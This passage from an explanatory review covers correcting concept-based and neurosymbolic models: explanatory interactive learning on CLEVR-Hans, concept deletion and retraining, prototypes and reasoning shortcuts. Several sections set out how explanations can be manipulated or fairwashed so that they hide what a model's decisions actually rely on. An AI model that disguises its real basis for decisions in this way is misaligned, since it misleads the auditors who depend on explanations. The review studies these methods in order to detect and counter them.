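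Mollapour and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean something closer to grounding in the sense used here. Their study has no inference layer that predicts a diagnosis, so the audit shows what the concepts respond to but not whether a decision would depend on them. The evidence for grounding is also limited, because with only seven regions, a mask that covers the optic disc will usually hide vessels as well, and black patches don't occur in real retinal photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that a correlation under masking does not prove causation.

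The study also examines whether the explanations point to clinically relevant regions, but those results are harder to use. For Qwen2.5-VL on two of the four datasets, nearly all the accuracy and F1 values are identical to figures the paper gives elsewhere for a different measure, which suggests a copying error.

Mollapour and colleagues planned to include Gemini, but their many queries with altered retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. Outside auditors may have the same problem with other commercial models, because the method requires querying a model repeatedly with slightly different versions of the same image.

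## Does correcting an explanation correct the decision?

When the colours red and gold appeared in Wüst and colleagues' programs, users could see that the system relied on a confounder, but removing that reliance is a separate task. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model shows a user its explanation, the user marks what is wrong with it, and further training pushes the model towards an explanation the user accepts, in the hope that the decision changes too.

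For some models, correcting the explanation is certain to correct the decision, because the explanation consists of the model's own parameters. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes one early example, EluciDebug, which sorts emails and explains its decisions by listing words and their weights. If the word "baseball" counts too strongly towards "personal", the user can lower its weight, and the classifier then uses the new number. When the inference layer is a neural network, however, the explanation is an estimate computed from the network, and training can change the estimate without changing the decision.

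### A network that reads a table of concepts

Stammer and colleagues designed their concept learner so that users could correct it in terms of concepts. Its extractor is built on Slot Attention, which divides an image into objects. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Ten *slots*, each a list of numbers, then compete for the positions in this grid:

B = softmax(k(F) · q(S)ᵀ / √D′),

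where F contains the features, S contains the slots, k and q are learned linear maps, and D′ is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax runs over the slots, so a position that gives most of its attention to one slot has little left for the others. The network updates each slot from the positions it has won, and after three rounds each slot ideally describes one object.

Another network predicts the shape, size, colour, material and position of each object from its slot. The result is a table with one row per object and one column per possible value, such as "cube", "sphere", "gray" or "red". For shape, size and colour, Stammer and colleagues set the most likely value to 1 and the others to 0, which removes the graded values that most easily leak information.

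The rows have no natural order, so the inference layer is a Set Transformer, a network that gives the same output whatever order the objects come in. Its attention layers relate each object to the others, so it can respond to combinations such as a large cube and a large cylinder. The network then pools the objects into one vector and scores the classes.

No rule can be read directly from this network, so Stammer and colleagues explain its predictions with Integrated Gradients. For a table z and a starting point of all zeros, the importance of entry j is

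IG_j(z) = z_j × ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂z_j dα.

If g is a weighted sum, this equals the entry's weight times its value. The explanation keeps only positive contributions. The paper's formula for this step is min(IG_j, 0), which would keep only the negative ones, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should be max(IG_j, 0).

### Turning feedback into a loss

Users give feedback as logical statements, which can apply to a single image, to a class ("if an image belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube") or to the whole dataset ("gray never matters"). For each table entry that matches the statement, the system puts a one in a second table, A, of the same size. One general statement can replace thousands of corrections to individual images. Feedback on heat maps works the same way, with a mask over the pixels instead of the table.

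*Positive feedback* marks the entries that the model should use. The added loss penalises the difference between the explanation e and the user's table:

λ/N × Σ (A_id − e_id)², summed over all N images i and table entries d.

*Negative feedback* marks the entries that the model should not use. For this, Stammer and colleagues adopted a penalty that Ross and colleagues had introduced in 2017:

λ × Σ (A_id × ∂/∂z_id Σ_k log y_ik)²,

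where y_ik is the probability that the model gives to class k for image i. The derivative measures how strongly the class probabilities respond to a small change in a marked entry. Entries with a zero in A can influence the prediction freely. In both cases λ determines how much the feedback counts relative to the class labels.

The loss for positive feedback constrains the Integrated Gradients explanation that the user sees, while the loss for negative feedback constrains the slope at the actual table values.

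A model with two inputs, "cube" and "gray", shows how such a loss can help. The model adds up its weighted inputs and predicts class 1 if the sum is above 3. In the training images, every cube is gray and nothing else is gray, so the inputs are always (1, 1) or (0, 0).

| Weights for cube and gray | Score of a gray cube | Score of a red cube | Penalty on "gray" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4, class 1 | 2, not class 1 | 4λ |
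| (4, 0) | 4, class 1 | 4, class 1 | 0 |

The label loss is the same for both models. Ordinary training tends towards the first, because two inputs that always have the same value receive the same updates, so weights that start equal stay equal. The penalty (here λ times the square of the weight for "gray") favours the second model, which is the only one that recognises a red cube. Positive feedback also favours the second model. The importance values for a gray cube, scaled to add up to 1, are (0.5, 0.5) for the first model and (1, 0) for the second, and only the second matches a user's target of (1, 0).

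### Results on CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans to test the method. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

| Class | True rule | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always gray |
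| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

In the test images, the large cube of class 1 has a random colour and the small sphere of class 2 can be rubber. A model that relies on the confounders will score well on the validation images and worse on the test images. CLEVR-Hans7 has four more classes, some of which depend on the number or position of objects.

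| Model and training | Hans3 validation | Hans3 test | Hans7 validation | Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional network, class labels only | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| convolutional network, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| concept learner, class labels only | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| concept learner, corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

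On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the concept learner's explanations removed about half of its test errors. Correcting the convolutional network's heat maps hardly helped, although the maps then highlighted the right objects more clearly. The network could still base its decision on the large cube's colour when its heat map correctly highlighted that cube.

Stammer and colleagues conclude that feedback on heat maps fails on this kind of data, but the results on CLEVR-Hans7 are more favourable. Heat-map feedback raised test accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while the concept learner gained 4.0 points from a higher starting point. Heat-map feedback may have helped more on this dataset because several of the additional classes depend on where objects are, which a heat map can show.

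The corrected explanations also came closer to the true rules. On the test images of CLEVR-Hans3, the difference between explanations and rules fell by 73%. On CLEVR-Hans7 it fell by 54% overall but by only 29% for two classes whose rules involve counting objects, and Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly. Test accuracy is better evidence about the decision than these figures are, because training directly reduced the same kind of difference, while the loss was never computed on images with differently coloured cubes.

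#### One rule for all classes

Positive feedback in these experiments consisted of the complete true rules. A more realistic user might notice only that gray keeps appearing in the explanations, so Stammer and colleagues also tested the single negative rule "never use gray" on all images. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

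Because the three classes are equally large, these figures imply that the average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 fell from (3 × 81.7 − 53.0) / 2 ≈ 96.1% before the correction to (3 × 83.3 − 83.5) / 2 ≈ 83.1% after it. The model classified about 229 more test images correctly in class 1 and about 194 fewer in classes 2 and 3.

Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage. Even that is uncertain, because overall accuracy after the correction had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across five training runs. The losses in the other classes are surprising, since neither of their rules involves gray. One possible reason is that the correction stops the network from identifying class 1 by its gray cube without specifying what to use instead, so the network starts to treat any large cube as sufficient. Images of classes 2 and 3 can also contain large cubes, and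 those images would then be misclassified.

#### A favourable test

The experiments made the task easier than it would be in practice. The users were simulated and always gave correct feedback. When they gave positive feedback, they supplied the true class rule for every training image. A person who can state the full rule could write it into the inference layer instead of training one.

The concept extractor had also learned from labels for every object in the original CLEVR scenes. Stammer and colleagues assumed that it was nearly perfect so that they could study errors in the inference layer alone. When they gave the inference layer the true concept values, the corrected model reached almost perfect test accuracy, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from the extractor. Feedback of this kind cannot repair an extractor whose "cube" column responds to gray things, because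 the user would see "cube" in the explanation and approve it.

### Changing the explanation but not the decision

The correction is less safe than it looked in the two-input model, which had only one column for colour. The actual table has eight, and exactly one of them is 1 for any object. An object is therefore gray whenever the other seven columns are all 0, so a model can rely on gray through those columns instead.

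Suppose the original model has a weight of 2 for "cube" and 2 for "gray". A disguised version has a weight of 2 for "cube", 0 for "gray" and −2 for every other colour, and adds a constant of 2.

| Object | Original model | Disguised model |
|---|---|---|
| gray cube | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| red cube | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 |
| gray sphere | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| red sphere | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |

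The two models' scores are identical for every possible object, and both models reject the red cube, but the penalty on "gray" is now zero. The explanation also looks right. For a gray cube, Integrated Gradients assigns 2 to "cube" and nothing to "gray", and the seven other colours get nothing because their values are zero. For a red cube, it assigns −2 to "red", but the explanation drops negative contributions, so the user sees only "cube" in both cases.

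In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) imagine a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every customer. Adding 1,000 times this expression to the score changes no decision, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, about 400 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An explanation based on these weights suggests that the bank decides almost entirely on financial grounds.

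Anders and colleagues also proved a general version for explanations based on slopes. Suppose the data vary along d directions in a space with D dimensions. Then for any model and any target explanation, there is another model with the same outputs on the data whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. Training determines how the output changes between realistic inputs, but not how it changes in directions that no real input takes. For images, almost all directions are of the second kind, so training leaves the explanation almost completely unconstrained.

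A concept table has fewer free directions, but Integrated Gradients still uses them. It evaluates the network on tables between the empty table and the real one, such as "half a cube that is half gray". No image produces such a table, so the network's behaviour there can change without affecting any prediction.

#### The same loss used to deceive

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) shows that ordinary training can find such models. The researchers fine-tuned image classifiers with an added loss on their heat maps. One version of the loss penalised the squared difference between the heat map and an arbitrary target, such as the frame of the picture. Positive feedback uses the same formula, but its target is the user's region instead of a meaningless one. Another version lowered the importance of the pixels that had originally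 mattered most, much as negative feedback does.

With the first loss, 97% of ResNet50's heat maps moved far enough towards the frame to count as fooled, while its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Heo and colleagues then tested whether the decisions had changed too, by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction deteriorated. For a network trained with the second loss, the original heat map was still an excellent guide to the pixels that mattered, while the new one was worse than a random order. The network was therefore still using its old evidence, even though its explanation had changed.

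Heo and colleagues found it much harder to deceive SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at many slightly altered copies of an image. Producing a convincing false heat map reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five most likely, by about 10%. Integrated Gradients also averages over many points, but it can still be deceived. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) left the network unchanged and made nearly invisible changes to the image. With six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, they could make the heat map for a picture of a dog look like the one for a cat without changing the predicted class.

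They trace this to the network's sharp bends. Many networks are built from units whose slope switches abruptly between zero and one, so two almost identical images can have the same output but very different slopes. Computing the explanation with the smooth function (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx)) in place of the abrupt switch limits how far the explanation can change, and a smaller β gives a tighter limit. Stammer and colleagues' concept learner has some protection against this attack because it rounds shape, size and colour. A tiny change to the image either flips one of these entries, which the user can see in the table, or leaves them all the same.

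People who manipulate explanations want to change a model's explanations without changing its decisions, which is the outcome developers hope to avoid when they supervise explanations. But both minimise a label loss plus an explanation loss, and on confounded training data neither term distinguishes a model whose decisions were corrected from one where only the explanations changed. Testing is needed to tell which one training has produced. On CLEVR-Hans3, test accuracy rose by almost ten points, so at least a large part of the correction was real.

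### Measuring both at once

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured separately how far supervision changes the explanation and how far it changes the decision. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used one of three confounders: a coloured square in the corner, the background itself, or a colour cast over the whole image. The confounder went with the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

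The study compared two families of training methods, both of which use a mask showing where the clothing is. The first adds a loss that either pushes the heat map to match the mask or penalises importance outside it. The second changes the training images. In its most successful form, called *Sufficiency*, the model also trains on copies of the images that show only the clothing.

| | Loss on the heat map | Training on the clothing alone |
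|---|---|---|
| Share of the heat map on the clothing | up to 14 points higher | modest gains |
| Accuracy without the confounder | at most 1.6 points higher | up to 4.8 points higher |

These are averages over several settings. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss using accuracy on the same unconfounded test images. Even so, the losses that most improved the explanations did little to improve the decisions.

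Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the models on images that contained only the clothing or only the confounder. Training on the clothing alone most reliably shifted the models towards the clothing, especially for corner squares and strongly confounded backgrounds. It helped less with colour casts, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothing. The heat-map losses compared more favourably on colour casts, although their gains were small.

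The improvement in the heat maps also depended on how they were computed. The training loss used gradients, and the gains carried over well to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They were weaker and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect. If the models had simply switched to relying on the clothing, the change should appear with every method.

One model seemed successful by almost every measure, but its heat maps became worse at predicting which pixels would affect its output. It was trained with both families of methods on images in which a corner square accompanied the class 95% of the time. It became more accurate without the square and relied more on the clothing, and its heat maps pointed to the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had shifted toward the clothing more than the decision had. The original heat maps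 had been quite faithful because they pointed to the square, which the model was using.

These experiments used heat maps, so the result may not carry over fully to concept tables. A table separates colour from shape even when they occupy the same pixels, which the heat maps could not do for the colour casts. This separation also makes it easy to change the training data instead of the explanation. A developer can copy the table for a gray cube, change "gray" to another colour and keep the class label. In the example with eight colour columns, the copy would be a red cube labelled as class 1. The original and the disguised model both give this cube a score of 2 and misclassify it, so the ordinary label loss now corrects them.

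Teso and colleagues list CAIPI among the methods that turn corrected explanations into new training data. Stammer and colleagues did not compare their losses with this approach on CLEVR-Hans. The approach requires the user to know that changing the colour does not change the label, which is the same knowledge that a rule against gray expresses.

### Removing a concept and retraining

A more direct correction is to delete the unwanted concept. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes an inference layer that assigns weights to individual concepts and to pairs of concepts. To remove a concept, the developer sets every weight that involves it to zero and scales up the remaining weights by a common factor. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates what the model's parameters would have been if the concept had never been in the training data. Both methods avoid retraining the model from scratch.

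In the examples above, deletion can fail in two ways. If we remove "gray" from the model with weights (2, 2), the weights become (2, 0), and even a gray cube now scores only 2 and falls below the threshold. Scaling the remaining weight up to 4 would repair this model, because "cube" is the only concept left. In the table with eight colours, deleting the column for "gray" does not delete the information, because an object with no colour marked must be gray.

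*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) identifies the same two problems in trained models. The remaining concepts may still carry some of the information from the deleted ones, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have learned too little about the others. Retraining on the same images does not solve the first problem because they still contain the confounder, so the paper's method, CBDebug, changes the data before retraining.

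It begins with the concepts that a user has deleted, such as "beach" or "forest" for a model that classifies birds. The old extractor scores every training image on these concepts. CBDebug then creates a second dataset in which it shuffles the class labels at random, so that the deleted concepts no longer reveal the class. A classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart. If η is the probability that an image's combination of scores and label comes from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

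u = η / (1 − η).

A dataset might contain 100 waterbirds, 90 of them photographed on water, and 100 landbirds, 90 of them on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations occurs about 50 times. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 50/90 ≈ 0.56, and one on land gets 50/10 = 5. In the weighted data, each kind of bird appears as often on land as on water, so the background no longer helps predict the kind of bird. Because a few images with large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters many of the low-weight images. For instance, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

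Six people each deleted concepts from two kinds of model on two datasets. PIP-Net represents concepts as typical image patches, while the post-hoc model uses phrases. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, where the confounder points to the wrong class.

| Version of the model | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
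|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the number of concepts. PIP-Net has roughly 100 to 200, while the post-hoc model has only 10 to 30, so deletion left it with few others to use. Ordinary retraining then reintroduced the confounder through other concepts. After users had deleted background concepts, the retrained bird model gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, its most important concepts were bird parts, such as "orange wings" and "blue upper tail".

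These accuracies are better evidence of changed decisions than a new list of concepts would be, because they measure the model's performance when the confounder is misleading. But the post-hoc model's improved accuracy on Waterbirds, 51.9%, is hardly better than guessing for that group, since the task has two classes. It also had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and Enouen and Galhotra caution that the post-hoc results vary a great deal. Reweighting without the altered images did slightly better, at 55.6%.

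They also replaced the users with a language model, which classified each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the task based on its phrase. On the face dataset CelebA, CBDebug then raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Some loss is expected because the confounder helps with most of the images. In all these experiments, a concept is either accepted or rejected for the whole task. A user could not delete "metal" for the spheres of CLEVR-Hans3 and keep it for the cubes, although the true rule for class 2 requires this.

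### Storing the correction as a rule

If the inference layer is a logical program, developers can avoid the explanation loss by adding the user's statement to the program. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) does this with a simulated robot that builds toy trucks. When the robot is about to use a wrong part, a teacher interrupts and states the rule, for example that the coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow. The system translates the sentence into logic, and its planner counts violations of the rule whenever it compares possible trucks.

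If the teacher only exchanged a yellow part for a red one without stating the rule, the robot could not know whether yellow was forbidden or red was required, or whether the rule applied to all trucks or only to dump trucks. Over 30 simulated sequences of 40 building tasks, the robot learned from fewer examples when the teacher stated general rules than when the teacher gave only demonstrations and the names of parts.

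The planner uses the stored rule directly, so there is no separate explanation that training could make misleading. The simulator supplied every object's outline and position, but the rule's effect still depends on the visual classifiers that identify which parts are yellow. Park and colleagues' rules do not change the visual features behind these classifiers, and a correct rule cannot make up for a badly grounded concept, as in the ambulance example with the faulty extractor.

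## What supervision gives concepts their intended meaning?

Feedback on the inference layer cannot repair the faulty driving model, because the layer's rule is already right. If the layer were a network, a user could try to correct it with an explanation loss that discourages using "red light" when a pedestrian is on the road. But the extractor outputs "red light only" for both pedestrians and real red lights, so a layer that ignored this output in one case would also ignore it in the other, and the car would drive through red lights. The extractor has to change, which requires information that separates the two cases. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to provide this information effectively without a significant annotation cost.

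### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is concept supervision. A single labelled image of a pedestrian without a red light contradicts the faulty model. However, a neural network can learn that image as an exception and still confuse pedestrians with red lights in other images.

In theory, people may need to label only a few concepts because the rule determines the rest. In the digit task MNIST-EvenOdd, each training pair is labeled only with its sum. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. Once the model reads a 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines the 6 and 4 + 8 = 12 determines the 8. The 6 then determines the 0, and the 8 determines the 2. A correct 9 does the same for the odd digits, so labels for just 4 and 9 eliminate all 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues counted.

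In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training set and trained three kinds of model: DeepProbLog, a network with the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which use fuzzy logic. Their F1 scores, averaged over the ten digits, were 0.01, 0.22 and 0.12 respectively. A model that recognised only 4 and 9, and did so perfectly, would score 0.2, so DeepProbLog had not learned even the two labelled digits. None of the models learned the intended reading of the digits, although it was the only one that fitted all the data.

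### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia get more out of a few labels by changing how the extractor classifies. It maps each image to a point z, and the *prototype* p_c of a concept value c is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability of c depends on how close the image is to that prototype:

P(c) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_c′‖²), summed over all competing values c′.

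If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 from the one for "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88. The model still learns from the rule on images without concept labels, but the prototypes limit how the rule can change a concept. In one example, the rule relates dogs, cats, ducks and sharks to mammals, birds and fish. For a picture of a dog, the size of the training signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost zero for "shark". In an ordinary network it is about 1.0 for all four. The rule can therefore hardly make the model classify something that looks like a dog as a shark. But if an image starts out closer to the wrong prototype, the same weighting favours the wrong concept.

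The table gives F1 scores for the concepts in DeepProbLog. The middle column is for an ordinary extractor that the researchers first trained on the labelled images. For the first two tasks, they also added more than 150 altered copies.

| Task | Labelled images | No concept labels | Ordinary extractor, pre-trained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
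| Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Prototypes made a large difference for digits. For coloured shapes, ordinary training on the same labels worked almost as well, so most of the gain came from the labels. On driving images, the F1 score doubled but stayed very low, although labelling 126 images with 21 concepts each requires 2,646 yes-or-no judgements. The standard deviation was 0.15, so the improvement is uncertain. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more combinations of concepts, but the low F1 score shows that it often used them for the wrong scenes.

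Every concept needs its own example. When one concept in Kand-Logic had none, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and with two such concepts it fell to 0.42. Without examples to locate the missing prototypes, the method places them near the average of the known ones.

Adding training images without concept labels can make the learned concepts less accurate. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the set of concept-labelled images fixed and added images labelled only with the correct action. An ordinary extractor's concepts became less accurate as they added more of these images, probably because training on them favours any concepts that lead to the right action. The prototype model was much less affected.

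Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of it. The proof assumes that all images with the same concept value lie closest to the same prototype, even if that prototype has the wrong name. The faulty driving model violates this assumption, because its "red light" detector puts scenes without a red light in different groups depending on whether they contain a pedestrian. The assumption therefore excludes the driving shortcut, so the labels only have to correct wrong names.

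#### One labelled image per digit

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a stored list of concept values that satisfy the rule. Its method, Soft-PNet, needs one labelled image per concept, from which it makes altered copies. For each training example, it scores several allowed solutions by how well they match the prototypes.

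Suppose two images show a 4 and a 6, and the label is 10. The prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.5 for 4, 0.3 for 2 and 0.2 for 9, and the second a probability of 0.6 for 6, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 1.

| Allowed pair | Score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 73% |
| 2 and 8 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 22% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 5% |

Training moves the network towards these shares, so the probability that the first digit is a 4 rises from 0.5 towards 0.73. Without prototypes, an untrained network's scores are arbitrary, and the same procedure reinforces whichever pair starts with the highest score.

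An earlier method that searched the allowed solutions without prototypes read only 27% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, compared with 96% for Soft-PNet. A second task was to decide whether small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits were valid. The earlier method judged 76% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly. Soft-PNet judged 90% of the boards and read 99% of the digits correctly.

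Galván-López and colleagues also retrained Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototype model with the semantic loss on MNIST-EvenOdd. The retrained model classified 85% of the digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, whereas the original paper reports 98% with a deviation of 1 point. They attribute the variation to training runs that ended in shortcuts, although differences in test images or settings may also have contributed. Prototypes therefore seem to make shortcuts less likely but not to prevent them reliably.

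It is less clear which part of Soft-PNet matters most. F1 for the Sudoku boards fell from 88.5% to 32.0% when Galván-López and colleagues removed the labelled examples, and to 2.7% when they kept the examples but let the method consider only one solution at a time. They still conclude that removing the labelled examples does the most damage. They leave driving images to future work.

### A second task or another rule

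Developers can also constrain the concepts by training the same extractor on several tasks. A second task can be driving the ambulance, which passes red lights in an emergency but stops for pedestrians. Training on the ambulance's correct actions reveals the faulty model's mistake.

| On the road | Correct action for the car | Correct action for the ambulance | Faulty model's concepts | Ambulance's action with these concepts |
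|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | none | go |
| red light | stop | go | red light | go |
| pedestrian | stop | stop | red light | go (wrong) |
| both | stop | stop | red light | go (wrong) |

The car's actions alone allow 26 shortcuts. Adding the ambulance's actions leaves 2² − 1 = 3, because only "pedestrian" and "both" still have the same pair of labels. With one of these shortcuts, the model predicts a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. A third task that depended only on the traffic light would eliminate all three.

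In an emergency, the label "stop" is equivalent to the concept "pedestrian". The second task therefore provides a concept label without an annotator, but only if somebody has recorded emergency drives with the relevant scenes.

Adding rules can also help, and Marconato and colleagues suggest more specialised constraints where feasible. For example, developers could add the rule that a red and a green light are never on together. The faulty model breaks this rule when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, because it reports both lights. If the training images include all six combinations of lights and pedestrians, the new rule reduces the number of shortcuts from 6⁴ × 2² − 1 = 5,183 to 4⁴ × 2² − 1 = 1,023. Many shortcuts remain because the extractor can satisfy the rule by not reporting the green light when a pedestrian is crossing.

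#### When the data allow only one solution

Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 result by He and Li that a task is learnable if and only if its constraints have a single solution. The result concerns what the data determine, and training can still fail. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) illustrates this with experiments that add more sums to the four already in MNIST-Half, the task with the digits 0 to 4.

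Takemura and Inoue's method writes the rules as a matrix in which each possible reading of the images has its own truth value. It then calculates how strongly each rule is violated. If two conditions have truth values a and b, the truth value of both holding is max(0, a + b − 1), so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The loss adjusts the readings responsible for a violation. Takemura and Inoue compared their method with others, including NeurASP, which calls a logic solver during training. The table gives the percentage of digits each system read correctly.

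| Training sums | DeepProbLog | LTN | NeurASP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 2 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| these and 0 + 2 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| these, 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| these, 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| these, 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The sums in the first row allow two shortcuts, and both misread every 2, 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test digits, so 41.1% is the accuracy we would expect from a model that learned either shortcut. Including the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the reading of 2, and the sums in the first row then determine the readings of 3 and 4. Only the intended reading fits from the second row on, but the new method still misread almost a third of the digits there.

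DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, so it cannot have fitted the training sums. Any model that got the first two sums right would classify zeros and ones correctly and score at least 41%. DeepProbLog's result is therefore not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense and must have another cause. LTN's 19.1% matches the share of zeros, which suggests that it classified every digit as 0.

Takemura and Inoue attribute the success of NeurASP and their own method to the direct link between each network output and a logical statement. But in their worked example, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read the first image as 2 and the second as 3. This is close to labelling the digits, and it would exclude the shortcuts even in the first row, where they apparently occurred. So it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the differentiable logic.

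A second experiment left images of 6 unlabelled and supplied the rule "if the image looks like a 9 upside down, it is a 6". A model can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 is if it never reads an upside-down image as a 9. NeurASP recognised none of the sixes, while the new method recognised 92.3%. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the new method recognised only 42.4%.

### Losses that need no labels

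Some remedies need neither concept labels nor new tasks, because they encourage general properties that good concepts should have. A reconstruction loss requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. An entropy loss encourages the extractor to use all concept values about equally often across the training images. A contrastive loss keeps altered copies of an image close together in the network's representation and moves different images apart.

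As in the digit example with two sums, reconstruction penalises shortcuts that merge concepts but not those that swap their names. The other two losses have the same limit. If the extractor labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian, it still uses both names and still separates different images.

The entropy loss can also reward the wrong concept frequencies. If 2% of driving images show a pedestrian, a loss that rewards predicting "pedestrian" in half of them pushes the extractor toward incorrect labels. The loss suits digit tasks better because each digit is fairly common.

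Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested reconstruction and entropy on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and with labels for 4 and 9. They did not include contrastive losses. The table gives F1 scores for the digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
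| reconstruction and labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| all three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| prototypes instead | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction alone left concept collapse at 0.70 in all three models, so in practice it did not even prevent concepts from merging. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that DeepProbLog and LTN match the prototypes only when all three measures are combined, but in their own figures, combining entropy and labels is enough.

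The two measures complement each other. If the extractor must use all ten digits, only one of the 35 shortcuts remains, and it swaps even digits with odd ones, reading a 4 as a 9 and a 9 as a 4. Labels for these two digits rule it out. But in theory labels alone also leave a single solution, so this doesn't explain why they failed. The entropy loss may have helped by keeping training from settling early on a few digits. With the semantic loss, the same combination reached only 0.31, so its success depends on the kind of model.

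### Reporting several possible concepts

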